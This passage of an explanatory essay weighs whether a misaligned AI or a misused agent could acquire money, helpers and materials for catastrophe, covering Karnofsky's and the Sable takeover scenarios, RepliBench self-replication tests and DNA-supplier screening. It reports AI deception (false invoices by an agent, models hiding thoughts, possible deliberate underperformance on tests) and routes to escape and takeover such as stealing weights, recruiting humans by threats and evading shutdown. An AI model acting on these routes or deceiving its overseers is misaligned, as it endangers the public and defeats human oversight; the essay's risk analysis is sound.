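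MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Kraus reports in a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), that they compare training to evolution. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but it left them with a taste for ice cream, which served that end poorly once supermarkets existed. Training a model to be helpful could likewise leave it with strange goals that show up only in new circumstances. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes.

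Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary caution would catch a dangerous system early. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone gave it control of a factory. They regard deception, such as a system behaving well until it has enough power to stop pretending, as an engineering problem that developers already test for. MIRI is much less optimistic and warns that training a model to avoid suspicious thoughts may only teach it to hide them.

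The trials of agents with money offer some evidence for both sides. Qwen 3.8's false invoices show that a model with a serious flaw had reached the market and received a budget. But the firm running the trial caught them at once, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Qwen was also using dishonest means to reach an ordinary goal, which is different from wanting to destroy anything.

### Where the money and the helpers would come from

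Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a hypothetical system with "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Economic productivity would bring in money, and social manipulation would help the system win support and escape control. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, and no agent that runs a shop is close to that level.

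Holden Karnofsky thinks the danger doesn't depend on superhuman abilities. His Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) considers a system that can do anything a person working remotely could do, but no more. He assumes that it appears around 2036 and that training it takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers that trained the system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could make money by trading or research and use it to rent more computers.

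Humans could switch those computers off, so the copies would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests that the copies could recruit human allies to rent servers and property for them. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might find it hard to recognise the danger. He expects the AIs to recruit some allies through deception or threats, and others by promising to treat them well after taking over.

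In this account, people mainly provide their legal identity, which is much harder to buy than an errand. The AIs Karnofsky describes could offer valuable inventions or instructions for making a fortune to anyone who signed a lease for them, which no current agent can do.

He deliberately leaves out the first condition by asking readers to assume that, "for some weird reason", AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He then considers whether they would win. Companies and governments would have their own AIs, but he thinks this wouldn't help if those systems joined the others. He also doesn't expect warning signs to be enough, because a population can go from peace to revolt quickly once it sees a chance of winning.

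Yudkowsky and Soares tell a more detailed story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, runs without supervision, gains access to laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. The Spectator reports that they think a new superintelligence would probably need human workers at first, and might have to manipulate them. Once the system has its own machines, it no longer needs to hire anyone, so workers and suppliers would have to stop it before then.

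### Does capability bring power?

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how far it can change its surroundings. They expect capabilities to keep growing, but think institutions can prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Financial controls and safety regulations already do some of this. So do engineering methods such as "least privilege", which gives a program only the access it needs for its task, and circuit breakers, which halt it at a fixed limit. A spending mandate is an example of least privilege, and a frozen card is an example of a circuit breaker.

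Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Laboratory tests of persuasion usually involve small requests, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, so success in them doesn't show that a model could talk somebody into a dangerous act. But an agent with money doesn't need this ability for most jobs, because a worker who accepts $60 to put up posters is acting in their own interest. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the limits of AI persuasion would mainly protect against requests that the worker knows to be dangerous.

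AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, replied to their essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that controls are useful while AI is close to human level, but doubts they would hold against something much more capable. It compares relying on them to using a secure website as protection against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. The usual precautions stop ordinary criminals, but an opponent with a state's resources will find another way in.

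AI Futures Project also argues that the least cautious users determine how quickly AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hospitals and courts adopt new prediction software very slowly, but doctors began consulting ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. AI access to bank accounts could spread the same way. Even if most operators set sensible spending limits, a misaligned system would need only one operator who didn't.

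Kraus finds many points in the Sable story where somebody could have stopped Sable. The AI company could have protected its model better, and the laboratories could have checked who was using them. Cheap AI monitors could have read Sable's emails for signs of a plot. By the time a superintelligence existed, there might be billions of other capable agents, some working to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that they might cooperate with each other instead.

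At the start of the story, Sable has just become able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Kraus, writing in December 2025, cited this as a sign of how advanced Sable was, and thought it implausible that the world would still have no meaningful AI regulation by then. Less than a year later, a mathematician at Anthropic found a proof with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes. Claude Fable 5.2, a public model from the same company, lost money on all five of its businesses in Andon Labs' December trial. So AI has gained one of Sable's abilities sooner than many people expected, but being this good at mathematics hasn't yet led to even modest success in business.

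### Physical bottlenecks

The physical world could also slow a destructive plan. A system that designs a weapon in a second still has to wait for deliveries, find equipment, and repeat failed experiments. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that a biological attack depends on materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, skill that people learn by practice and can't easily write down. An AI that supplies information removes only some of these obstacles.

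An agent with money could try to hire specialists for their know-how, but they are much harder to deceive than couriers, who can carry a box without understanding what is inside. The knowledge an experienced scientist is hired for would also let them recognise a dangerous request. There are also far fewer specialists, so an agent can't keep asking until one agrees.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to overcome such delays. In Kraus's summary, it would rely on simulations, learn more than people can from existing data, and use its earliest experiments to build faster laboratories. This might save a lot of time, but Kraus doubts that it would make self-copying microscopic factories easy to invent, especially for a system only moderately better than people. AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, where somebody has to build robots and refit factories,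 but expects AI to help overcome them.

The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for the next few years, while a system has to use other people's laboratories and wait for deliveries. It applies less to a system that has already operated freely for a decade.

### Tests of acquiring resources

Evaluators have tried to measure whether models could obtain money and computers on their own. In early tests that grew out of the TaskRabbit experiment, METR gave simple agents twelve tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. In 2023 the agents could complete only the easiest tasks.

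In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a larger set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks covered four abilities a model would need to spread by itself: obtaining resources, getting hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), copying itself onto other computers, and staying there. The institute tested five models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating itself. The models could rent cloud computers but struggled with identity checks by banks and other companies.

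The best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to nine groups. Ten attempts make a large difference. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, an even chance of at least one success means that

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5

which gives p ≈ 0.067. A model could therefore reach this mark while failing 93 per cent of single attempts. That may be good enough for a program that can quietly try again, but a bank that has rejected one false application is likely to look harder at the next.

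By December 2025, the institute's best results on its replication tests had risen to about 60 per cent, but it still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed. The tests also measure what a model can do when asked, so they don't show whether it would try without being asked.

Passing a set of separate tasks is a much lower bar than the one that worries MIRI. MIRI quotes an older Anthropic safety threshold for AI that could keep copying itself, "accumulating resources" and avoiding shutdown in the real world indefinitely. To do that, a system would have to cover its own costs month after month:

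income ≥ purchases + computing

The leading models pass this test easily in Andon Labs' simulation but fail it with real customers. Luna's sales over four months didn't even cover its computing bill. A system that failed at honest trade might still not run out of money, because it could steal or run on computers that somebody else pays for.

The results may understate what a model can do. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench as a test and played it badly, partly out of suspicion, and a misaligned model might deliberately do worse in a test of dangerous abilities. The results may also overstate a model's abilities, because a simulated bank is usually less thorough than a real one and does not call the police.

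### Why a few suppliers can matter more than many workers

An agent that needs a parcel carried can choose from thousands of people, so it can easily replace a courier who refuses. If a plan depends on a product that only a few firms make, those firms are in a better position than the courier to stop it.

Most importantly, a manufacturer has to know what it is making, so an agent can't hide what it is ordering even if it hides the purpose. A specialist firm also employs people who understand the product, keeps records for years, and could lose its business if it supplied an attack. Most gig workers have none of these reasons or resources to investigate.

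Synthetic DNA is the best-known example. Researchers order it for ordinary work in medicine and biology, and companies make it to their specifications. Suppliers can screen both customers and orders. Customer screening checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. Order screening compares the requested sequence with those of known dangers, and a suitably trained person reviews anything that raises concern. Each check can catch problems the other misses, such as a dangerous order from a real scientist or a harmless-looking one from an impostor.

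Many large suppliers screen voluntarily under the rules of an industry consortium founded in 2009. In the US, a 2024 White House framework was meant to require institutions with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace it. A funding condition is weaker than a law requiring every supplier to check every customer. A year after the order, Kapoor and Narayanan were still calling for better screening. They also want governments to track access to dangerous materials and have trusted experts look for gaps in the defences.

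Having few suppliers helps most when they share what they learn. Suppose each supplier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a dangerous order, independently of the others. The table shows the chance of stopping a customer who approaches all of them.

| Number of firms | Firms keep refusals to themselves | First refusal alerts the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 40 | 13% | 95% |

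The last column assumes that alerts always work and that the firms act on them. Real firms also have to keep customers' research confidential, and too many false alarms would delay useful medical work. But firms can solve these problems far more easily than thousands of strangers on a job site, who don't know one another and each see only one errand.

Screening doesn't require knowing whether the customer is a person, an AI agent or a person working for one, so it would help against both misuse and misalignment. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their view of AI as merely a new tool but says their policy conclusions may still be right. It argues that not slowing down work on defences is especially important because AI isn't normal.

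Suppliers can't prevent every attack, because arson needs no unusual physical product and a cyberattack may not either. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn against relying on one chokepoint. Their warning is about restricting access to AI models, which they think would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, but it applies to DNA suppliers too. If a new technique let customers make the DNA themselves, a defence that relied only on screening would fail.

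### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence is much better for some of the six conditions than for others, and it is different for a person with a destructive aim than for a misaligned system.

| Condition | Person misusing an agent | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive aim | Well documented | Extrapolation from theory and from smaller failures, such as lying to suppliers |
| Money that nobody cuts off | A person can supply it, though banks may block it | Success on parts of replication tests, but losses in real businesses |
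| A long plan | Year-long simulations and real shops, run with human help | The same, with the added difficulty of hiding from the operator |
| Every physical step for sale | Good evidence for errands, little for controlled products | The same |
| Workers who don't stop it | Real cases of arson and sabotage, some of which failed | Extrapolation from those cases |
| No outside intervention in time | Police and suppliers have stopped some plots and missed others | Extrapolation |

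None of this evidence concerns a plan on a catastrophic scale. A recruit who burns down a warehouse for money shows that people can be hired to do serious harm, but a plan to kill millions would need more steps, rarer materials and probably more people who understood what they were doing.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because the true probability may be zero and further research could show this. They distrust numerical estimates of the risk, which vary enormously and can't be based on similar past events. MIRI's research leaders, for example, put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't act soon. AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely, yet nobody proposes ignoring that risk. It adds that in early 2020 some people dismissed a coronavirus pandemic because it hadn't happened yet. This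 argument is a good reason to prepare for an uncertain risk, but it doesn't support MIRI's figure.

The agents' losses in the commercial trials are also less reassuring about misuse than they seem. The agents lost money mainly because they couldn't find customers, which a destructive plan doesn't need. Someone who already has money would depend on an agent's ability to order goods, hire people and keep records, the parts of business that agents do best. The losses are more relevant to a misaligned system that has to earn its own money.

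Even so, these results are weak evidence about what a far more capable system could do. In less than two years, the best models went from occasional collapses to steady profits in Andon Labs' simulations, so the remaining weakness in selling may not last. But better planning alone wouldn't let an agent sign a lease in its own name or get a DNA supplier to fill an order the supplier had reason to refuse. To learn whether those barriers hold, evaluators would have to test the banks and suppliers as well as the models, with the firms' consent and harmless orders.
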